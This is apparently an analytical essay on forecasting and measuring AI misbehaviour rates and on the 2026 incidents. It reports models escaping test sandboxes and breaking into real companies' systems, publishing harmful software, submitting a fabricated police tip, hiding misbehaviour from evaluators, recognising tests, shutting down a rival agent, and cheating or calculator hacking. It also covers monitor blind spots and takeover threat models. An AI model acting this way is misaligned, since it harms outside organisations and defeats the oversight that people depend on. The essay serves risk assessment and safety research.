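A single unusual prompt can change the forecast a lot. If the riskiest of the 1,000 prompts had a probability of one in 1,000, a line through the same two points would give a forecast of about one in six for 100,000 prompts. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

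Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. But their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

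They also forecast the chance that at least one response would show the behaviour, which can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. For example, if each of 500,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is 99%. With 1,000 prompts, these forecasts were off by an average factor of about 20.

The method assumes that the sample comes from the same mix of prompts as later use, which stops being true when attackers change their approach. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the sample, while forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion means going a thousand times further. In most of the tests they measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model could word the same dangerous advice in many other ways.

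Later work addresses some of these problems. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer, then used 30% of their prompts to predict the worst cases among the other 70% fairly accurately. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to measure the probability of individual rare events more precisely, rather than forecast how risk grows with use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method that doesn't require access to a model's internals, and uses it to estimate how often ten open-weight models and two leading commercial ones would use extreme amounts of computing resources. These estimates apply to a reference set of prompts, so converting them into rates in real use still requires knowing how often people send similar prompts.

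### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already runs a similar model can use real prompts to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next response. Another model checks these responses for misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI repeats the check on the new model's real conversations and compares the two rates.

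Across about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where the methods could be compared, the forecasts predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests made from prompts that had caused trouble before.

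Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Its main advantage was in detecting changes in rates. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

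Simulations are still unlikely to catch very rare failures. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, much as Angell and colleagues do with altered models.

### What monitoring finds and misses

Once people are using a model, developers can monitor its real behaviour. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that monitoring inside the company found occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. Together, these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). Anthropic gives the same limit for Claude Mythos 5.1, and says its monitoring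 found no deliberate underperformance or long-term deception.

The risk of misbehaviour per task can be higher than the rate per completion. Williams and colleagues note that an agent may make hundreds of calls to other software during one task. If a task takes 200 completions and each has a 0.01% chance of misbehaviour, about 2% of such tasks will include at least one instance.

A monitor also misses cases. If people have checked its alarms and removed the false ones, then

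true rate = confirmed cases ÷ (monitored runs × share of cases that the monitor catches).

The table shows the effect over a million monitored runs. The last column applies the rule of three to a monitor that has found nothing.

| Share of cases caught | Estimated true number if the monitor finds 100 | Highest likely number if the monitor finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 3 |
| 80% | 125 | 4 |
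| 10% | 1,000 | 30 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 300 |

URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of an assessment by the evaluation group METR, says that monitors at AI companies caught more than 80% of misbehaviour cases in artificial scenarios. Missed cases would have little effect on estimates if monitors did as well in real use, but a monitor probably catches clumsy misbehaviour more often than hidden misbehaviour. Suppose it catches 90 of 100 clumsy cases and 1 of 100 hidden ones. Dividing the 91 detections by 0.9, the catch rate for clumsy cases, gives an estimate of about 101 cases, roughly half the true total of 200.

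The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute calls its estimates of how often models cheat lower bounds, because its automatic monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models would not have found all the missed cases, since they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

A low rate of misbehaviour per monitored completion doesn't cover activity that never reaches a monitor. A blog post on Anthropic's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters for dangerous content. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* says the company also disclosed that agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

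Developers have responded by monitoring more. OpenAI now monitors all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. But it says Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may catch a smaller share of misbehaviour even though it monitors more use.

### Tests that offer a chance to cheat

In a scenario test, researchers put a model in a situation where misbehaviour is possible and tempting, then count how often it misbehaves. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes such tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

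These are not rates in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations in which a model could cheat. For ordinary use,

share of tasks with cheating = share that offer a chance to cheat × share of those chances the model takes.

If one task in 100 offers a chance to cheat like those in the tests, Fable 5.2 would cheat on about 0.04% of tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash on about 0.6%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that agents meet such chances "many times a day in ordinary work". With 20 chances a day, an agent using Fable 5.2 would cheat about once a day, and one using GPT-6.2 Astra about once every six days.

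The choice of scenarios also affects the result. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs a similar test called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating on CheatBench, nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating, so the rate also depends on how people word their requests.

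Estimated misbehaviour rates for Claude Mythos Preview vary widely. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of its system card, reports that the model got round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions in monitored use. It took destructive actions in 0.8% of tests in a simulated working environment, and in 18–25% of tests where it continued transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool. The first figure covers a different kind of misbehaviour from the other two, but much of the gap comes from how often each setting presents situations likely to prompt misbehaviour.

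Scenario tests are most useful for comparing models in the same situations and for showing that a behaviour is possible. On the same simulated test, Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.5 took destructive actions 25% of the time. The drop since then is good evidence of improvement in those situations, though neither figure predicts how often users will lose their files.

### What "very low" means

Developers usually describe the risk of a catastrophe in words, and the risk can rise without changing the description. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) described the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) rated the overall risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers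 didn't intend) as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

If one reader takes "very low" to mean one in 1,000 and another one in a million, they will disagree about how surprising an incident is. Nobody can check the calibration of such ratings unless the people who give them state the probabilities they mean. Still, giving a verbal rating with an argument that readers can examine can be more honest than giving a figure like 10⁻⁹ with no data behind it.

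Anthropic set out such an argument in its August 2026 Risk Report, which changed the rating for misalignment to "low". The report covers eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models and copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic separately assessed the risks from routes nobody has thought of and from people or models that deliberately make a model misaligned, and judged both to be low.

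For accidental misalignment that causes harm through one of the eight routes, the estimated risk is the product of up to three factors: how likely the misalignment is to exist, how much harm it would do unchecked, and how likely safeguards are to fail. The ratings are roughly as follows.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood that it exists | Expected harm if unchecked | Likelihood that safeguards fail |
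|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and present only in certain situations | Low, combined with expected harm | Low, combined with likelihood | Low |

Dividing the risk like this makes disagreements easier to locate. A critic can accept that known misbehaviour is mostly harmless but doubt that Anthropic would have found the other kinds. But the factors aren't independent, because several depend on the same assumption.

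The estimate depends on the assumption that models are unlikely to be good at deliberately evading oversight. If that is true, Anthropic would probably have noticed severe misalignment, so its absence from the records is good evidence that it doesn't exist. Finding no visible signs of severe misalignment reduces its odds by a factor of 100 if it would leave such signs 99% of the time, but only by a factor of 2 if it would leave them half the time.

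The same assumption supports the safeguards. Suppose that if it is true, there is a one in 1,000 chance of severe, widespread misalignment and a one in five chance that safeguards fail. The chance of both is 0.02%. If it is false, suppose the two chances are 10% and 90%, which gives 9%. Someone who is 95% confident in the assumption should then put the overall risk at

0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.09 ≈ 0.5%,

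more than 20 times the figure that takes the assumption for granted. These numbers are invented, but any serious doubt about whether Anthropic would notice misbehaviour has a similar effect.

Anthropic gives reasons to think it would notice misalignment. It found no severe misalignment in similar but weaker models. When its researchers trained models to misbehave in many situations, the misbehaviour was easy to spot. It also argues that a model trying to cause harm would usually try more than once, and that monitors would catch at least one attempt. If a monitor has a 50% chance of catching each of ten independent attempts, it will catch at least one 99.9% of the time. But if the monitor can't recognise that kind of attempt, it may miss all ten. Anthropic accepts that deliberately poor work is especially hard to detect.

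### Why AI rates are harder to trust than most

Some problems with these estimates hardly arise for displays or batteries. One is that a language model can often distinguish a test from real use. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2 to another copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. The copy classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, and 5.38% of real conversations.

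A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned in 1.2–26.8% of runs, in its written reasoning, that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. But models don't always write down such thoughts. *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that in about 29% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity showed signs that it was privately considering whether it was being tested.

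Tests will understate misbehaviour if models behave better when they think they're being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 99% of tests and 5% of real conversations, its measured rate will be 0.01% and its real rate 0.95%. The gap may be much smaller for real models, but testers can't measure it from the tests alone. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentions being evaluated much more often than its predecessor did, and that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that this made Apollo's tests somewhat useless.

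Replaying real conversations helps, because signs of test awareness then appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Replaying is harder for agents, whose next step may depend on files and websites that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the missing software. At first, a model acting as judge mistook the imitation for real software in only 11.6% of comparisons. After they gave the imitator the original transcript, a copy of the code and other information, the judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. Anthropic has also tried suppressing the signals inside a model that are associated with suspecting a test.

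A model might also deliberately keep its misbehaviour rare. If it could choose to misbehave only once in 10,000 runs, it might pass most tests. The Mythos Preview system card includes an evaluation of whether the model can deliberately take an action at a very low rate.

A company may run thousands of copies of one model, which share their flaws as Waymo's taxis do, so many can fail at once. Suppose 10,000 copies run every day. If each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, about one will fail per day. If instead some event makes all of them fail together once in 10,000 days, the average rate is the same, but the company would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures in three years. For this kind of failure, the rule of three should count separate days or events, because 10,000 clean runs on one ordinary day amount to only one test.

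The best evidence for shared flaws comes from attacks on different models. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a 2025 competition in which people tried 1.8 million times to make 22 models break their rules. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and one prompt succeeded between 45% and 58% of the time on three versions of Google's Gemini. Identical copies of a model should share even more flaws, although random choices will still make some copies respond differently. Once a developer finds a flaw, though, a single update can correct every copy.

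Updates also make past records less useful, as the 2021 rewrite did for the air traffic system. Williams and colleagues' data came from four versions of GPT-5 over about eight months. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more while each version was in use than from one version to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the model during that use.

The old records are still somewhat useful, as the forecasts for GPT-5.4 showed, but they can't be used to predict a new kind of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, so no count from earlier versions would have included it. Williams and colleagues later found it by running their simulation on GPT-5.1, which suggests that developers should repeat such tests for every new version. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so finding it is only weak evidence that the simulation would catch a much rarer failure.

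## The AI incidents of 2026 and the official risk ratings

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar behaviour. Over the next three months, it reported break-ins by its models, raised its official rating of the risk from misaligned models, and changed its explanation of what had gone wrong.

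### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that in six of these runs, a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Four of the six were runs of the same exercise by Claude Opus 4.7 against the same company, so Anthropic counted them as one incident. Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model caused the other two incidents, one each.

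In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems ran it before the site removed it about an hour later. The research model broke into one company's systems, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

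Six runs in 141,006 is a rate of about 4 in 100,000. The four Opus runs were not independent, though, so it is better to count them as one incident, for a total of three, when judging how uncertain the rate is. By the method used earlier for Concorde, three incidents are consistent with any rate from about one in 230,000 runs to one in 16,000.

The earliest of these runs took place in April. Anthropic did not notice any of them until its July review, and neither did the two affected organisations that it managed to reach. Before the review, someone who took the lack of reports to mean no failures could have applied the rule of three to the same 141,006 runs and concluded with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 2 in 100,000. That limit would have been half the rate the review found, because the rule works only if someone would have noticed a failure.

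Anthropic concluded in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had reason to think everything they could reach was part of the exercise, and none seemed to pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, its newest, had stopped without being told to.

AECL had told hospitals that its radiation machine could not have caused their patients' injuries. Anthropic, by contrast, searched for incidents that nobody had reported and never doubted that they had happened, but its explanation still made them weaker evidence about the models. If the open connection was the main cause, the incidents were mostly evidence that Anthropic and Irregular had set up their tests badly, and estimates of how often the models misbehaved could stay much the same.

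### The August rating

On 14 August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The report covered Mythos 5 and another internal model as they stood on 15 July, eight days before the search for break-ins began. Anthropic said its evidence could still plausibly support the old rating, but it had raised it mainly because it was less certain. It listed several limitations, including that models might be better at hiding their capabilities than it believed, that they might recognise tests more often, and that some kinds of misalignment might be harder to find.

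It can be reasonable to stand by an argument for "very low" risk and still give a higher rating. Ord and colleagues' distinction between the stated and the overall estimate explains why. The argument still leads to the same stated estimate, but it is now more likely to be wrong, which raises the overall estimate.

The invented figures used earlier for Anthropic's rating illustrate how the overall estimate depends on Anthropic's confidence in its assumption that its models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight.

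| Confidence in the assumption | Risk if it is true | Risk if it is false | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.02% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 0.02% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 0.02% | 9% | 1.8% |

A little evidence is enough to move from the first row to the second. Someone who is 95% confident in the assumption should drop to about 90% after seeing evidence that is twice as likely if the assumption is false as if it is true.

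ITmedia, a Japanese technology site, instead attributes the higher rating to the models' behaviour in tests. In one experiment, Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent, and models in that setting also hid some of their misbehaviour from their evaluators. The two accounts are compatible, because if models hide misbehaviour in a test, there is reason to be less confident that Anthropic would notice it elsewhere.

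Raising the rating was the right kind of response. A company that reported only its stated estimate would have left the rating at "very low". But the ratings are words rather than numbers, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, or how much of the increase was due to the incidents.

### From a bad connection to bad reasoning

The operational explanation was already in doubt. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection left open by mistake was not the cause.

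By the end of the month Anthropic had changed its position. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems before.

In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. The July review had missed this incident because it overlooked a whole set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. The incident went unnoticed for about seven months, until Anthropic found the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR.

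Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but finding four out of four known incidents shows, with 95% confidence, only that the search catches at least about 47% of such incidents. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like before it began, and unfamiliar kinds of incidents may be harder to spot.

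The new diagnosis relied on replays, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the original run, sometimes after editing the evidence in front of it, and counted how often it did the same thing. They also showed pieces of the evidence, one at a time, to other copies of the model. Copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised only three pieces, or about 1%, as signs that it was on the real internet.

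Stronger evidence that its target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. Just before committing to publish the harmful software, it wrote in about 11% of replays that the target might be real. With clearer evidence, it wrote this in 88% of replays, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. Only an outright statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped it from taking its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

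When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped at once in 90% of replays, but when they gave the reminder three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. A developer who tested the reminder only right before a harmful action could easily overestimate how well it would work in a long task.

In July, Anthropic had treated the models' written reasoning as good evidence of what they believed. It later said it should have been more careful. The replays are useful here because they don't depend on a model describing its own reasons accurately. However, the edited transcripts don't exactly reproduce the original conditions, and AI graders did most of the scoring.

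The research model's decision to stop also looked less encouraging after Anthropic replayed that part of the run, because the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of ending the attack within 120 actions and a 90% chance within 400. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth. The good outcome had depended partly on luck, as it had for the Lion Air flight that landed safely the night before the crash.

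The test setup still mattered a great deal. In another experiment, researchers told the research model that it could abandon a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When its target went offline, it gave up within four turns every time. Better instructions might have prevented that incident. Similarly, a bad sensor reading set off the Lion Air Flight 610 accident, but the aircraft's software pushed the nose down. Anthropic was wrong to put so much of the blame on the connection, just as investigators would have been wrong to blame only the sensor.

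### What an average of 4 in 100,000 conceals

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to find out how newer models would behave. In the simulation of Mythos 5's run, the exercise had no solution within the permitted limits, so a model could succeed only by breaking them. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for each of the newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

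These figures and the original rate look wildly inconsistent, but they have different denominators.

| Cases counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| All transcripts in the September search (7 runs in about 481 million) | About 1.5 in 100 million |
| All runs in the July review (6 in 141,006) | About 4 in 100,000 |
| Simulated replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |
| Simulated replication, Mythos 5 | About 80% |

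The figure in the first row is so low mainly because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to break into anything. It would be a poor estimate of how often Claude misbehaves when it has the opportunity. The July figure has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it averages over many exercises in which the model could reach its intended target or never discovered the open connection.

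As with Gray Swan's cheating tests, the average depends on how often a run presents such an opportunity and how often the model takes it. If the model takes it 80% of the time, six break-ins in 141,006 runs imply seven or eight opportunities, or about one in every 19,000 runs. If the model had taken it 30% of the time, the same opportunities would have produced about two break-ins. That is a real improvement, but most of the protection would still come from the opportunities being rare. If companies gave agents ten times as many impossible tasks with open connections, a model that behaved as before would cause ten times as many incidents.

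This calculation is only a rough guide. The replication copied Mythos 5's run, but Opus 4.7 carried out four of the six break-ins. Anthropic also chose the scenario because a model had behaved badly in it, and in related tests Mythos 5 was unusually willing to cross boundaries. The 80% figure comes from one model in one chosen scenario, so it can't serve as a general rate for hacking exercises, much less for ordinary use.

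It is also uncertain whether the models would do the same on the real internet. Whenever the newer models acted harmfully in a replication run, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might have held back if real companies had been at risk. But Mythos 5 said the same thing during the actual incident, when it was false, so such a statement is weak evidence that a model would behave better outside a simulation.

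A better score on a known test may also exaggerate progress. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that in an earlier test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs. Several later models never did so, but Anthropic warned that they might have been exposed to the test beforehand. The evidence of progress on biased reasoning is somewhat better, because the newer models also had the lowest rates on a separate test that Anthropic had kept out of training.

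### The October reports

On 9 October, Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, this time during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Exame lists four kinds of action in the report, including exploiting server flaws and evading limits on data access.

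In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was producing examples of how to interact with web pages. It found a police page about an unsolved murder, invented a tip and submitted it. Its instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but did not mention submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Philadelphia's police said it was unacceptable that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident.

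Anthropic said the actions had little impact and involved neither customer data nor its own internal systems. It restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked. These cases were much less serious than the break-ins, but they make it harder to dismiss the break-ins as a product of hacking exercises, because Haiku overstepped limits when nobody had asked it to attack anything.

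Later that month, METR gave an outside opinion on the August rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

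The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Both parties had largely the same evidence, so their agreement isn't equivalent to a full second inspection.

However, the reviewers reached the same rating by a different argument. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe is fairly safe even if Anthropic has misjudged its motives. The overall estimate therefore depends less on whether Anthropic would notice misalignment, though a model that hid its abilities could defeat both arguments.

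This route to low risk may not last. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is seriously misaligned and a one in 1,000 chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. The risk is then 0.02%. If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned but has a one in 50 chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 0.4%, even though the alignment methods are no worse.

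The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's finding that, since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October. An argument based on the limited abilities of models in July is therefore weak evidence about these newer models until somebody tests them.

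In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

### Anthropic's case that the catastrophic risk is still low

Anthropic accepts that the break-ins were serious and more severe than anything it had described in its system cards. It denies that they reveal a new kind of misalignment. In every case, a single copy of a model was trying to complete the task it had been given. Anthropic found no coordination between copies, no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide the evidence. Some of the models had tried to end the exercise.

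The lack of concealment is good evidence against the worst explanation, that the model had a hidden plan. Suppose a merely reckless model would leave an open record 95% of the time, while a model with a hidden plan would do so 30% of the time. An open record then cuts the odds of a hidden plan by a factor of about three. Anthropic can therefore reasonably say that the incidents should raise estimates of recklessness much more than estimates of hidden plans.

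But when researchers interrupted Mythos 5 to ask about possible harm, it acknowledged some in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they described the question as private. This suggests that what the model reports depends partly on who it expects to read the answer, though it doesn't show that the model was plotting anything. That dependence matters for a company that relies on reading its models' reasoning.

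Anthropic's other main argument is that ordinary users have protection that the tests lacked. The models ran without their usual filters because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and that a separate safeguard for autonomous coding would have blocked two of them. Anthropic ran these checks after the incidents, when it knew what to look for, but they are relevant to how often users will see anything similar.

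A new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. This is a common-cause failure, since the same biased reasoning led the model to attack. Multiplying the model's attack rate by the monitor's usual miss rate would therefore understate the risk.

Anthropic's explanation has to meet the conditions for excluding an incident, which include showing the cause and checking the fix. The open connection partly meets these conditions, since without it the models in those exercises could not have reached real companies. But it is not a full explanation, because the replays and the British test showed that the models' own behaviour contributed, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

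Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its environment and attacked other systems. It had not behaved as badly before this training. The experiment shows that such exercises can produce this behaviour, and some had slipped into Anthropic's real training. But it doesn't show how much those exercises contributed to these four incidents.

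The excuse would also have sounded weak in advance. If Anthropic had announced in June that its estimates left out tests mistakenly connected to the internet, readers would have asked how often that happened. When Anthropic later checked its recent internal tests, it found other setup errors that models had used, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

Continuing to run the tests is easier to defend. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. It resumed them with stronger isolation, explicit limits in the instructions and a monitor that blocks suspicious actions as they happen. Suppose these changes cut the number of dangerous situations from eight to one per 141,000 runs, the model acts badly in 30% of them, and the monitor misses one case in ten. The expected number of break-ins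 falls to

1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

Even if the monitor missed every case, the result would be only 0.3, because the isolation doesn't depend on the monitor. This is the right way to argue for continuing after an incident, because it uses the revised estimate of the model's behaviour and adds protection that can fail separately. But Anthropic has not published numbers like these, and the companies whose systems were at risk had no say in the tests.

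### The critics' case

Some of the criticism concerns how Anthropic explained the incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin objected that the company had told Congress the incidents were better explained by a misconfiguration than by misaligned goals, and had later backed away from that explanation. According to thezvi, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

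The September assessment supports one claim in the letter, that there were no goals beyond the task. But a model can be misaligned without having a larger goal of its own. Most people would not give a key to someone who broke into a stranger's office to finish an assignment on time, even if he had no plan to take over the building.

thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* makes a broader complaint. It argues that many people at Anthropic believe they will muddle through because they run things better than their rivals, even though the reports of misalignment show deep problems. Its evidence about attitudes comes largely from private conversations. The incidents only partly support the argument, because better operations can fix some of the causes.

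A stronger criticism is that Anthropic might not notice a serious problem. Its pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the Mythos 5 incident. It had mostly reviewed only samples of its evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had run. Its automated monitors had flagged some faulty training exercises, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so those exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. METR (2026) had already questioned in March how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were.

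The incidents are evidence about whether the argument for a low rating is wrong, so they affect the second term in Ord and colleagues' formula. They do not show that a catastrophe is likely. Critics have good reason to use the incidents this way, and Anthropic has since accepted much of their argument. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's November statement that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it".

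In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful models might try to undermine human control, and that good scores may mean only that training has taught a model to do well on the tests. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. If she is right, a rating of "low" is a judgement that outsiders can't check, and an auditor who confirms that a company followed its own method has not confirmed that the method works. Her argument is a reason to be unsure of any risk estimate, including a critic's, but it doesn't establish that the risk is high.

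Paul Christiano, a researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the risk is high. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. By his account, OpenAI's models ended up in control of the computer cluster running their test. He says the main differences were that the models did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

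His comparison resembles the way the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission scores near misses. If a takeover needed four independent steps, each with a one in ten chance, the risk would be one in 10,000. Once two had happened, it would be one in 100. But the commission's analysts have a model of the plant and records of how often its parts fail. Nobody has comparable data on how often a model that breaks out of a test would go on to treat people as obstacles, and Christiano and Anthropic disagree most about that step.

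The break-ins are strong evidence that models can carry out some of the earlier steps toward a takeover and will sometimes do so unprompted, but they are much weaker evidence about the later steps. Break-ins and takeovers are different kinds of failure, so a rise in the rate of break-ins doesn't justify raising the estimated risk of a takeover by the same factor.

Christiano and METR also disagree less than they seem to. METR judged the models that Anthropic had in July, and based its judgment mostly on their limited abilities. Christiano expects those abilities to grow very quickly and thinks a group of models could attempt to overthrow a government as early as next year. Both could be right, since the August rating can be fair for the July models without being a good reason for confidence about later models.

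METR is separately investigating the four break-ins under an initial eight-week agreement that can be extended. Anthropic has given it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. This should let METR check Anthropic's claim that its models showed no wider goals and hid nothing, which METR's October reviewers could not do from the risk report alone.
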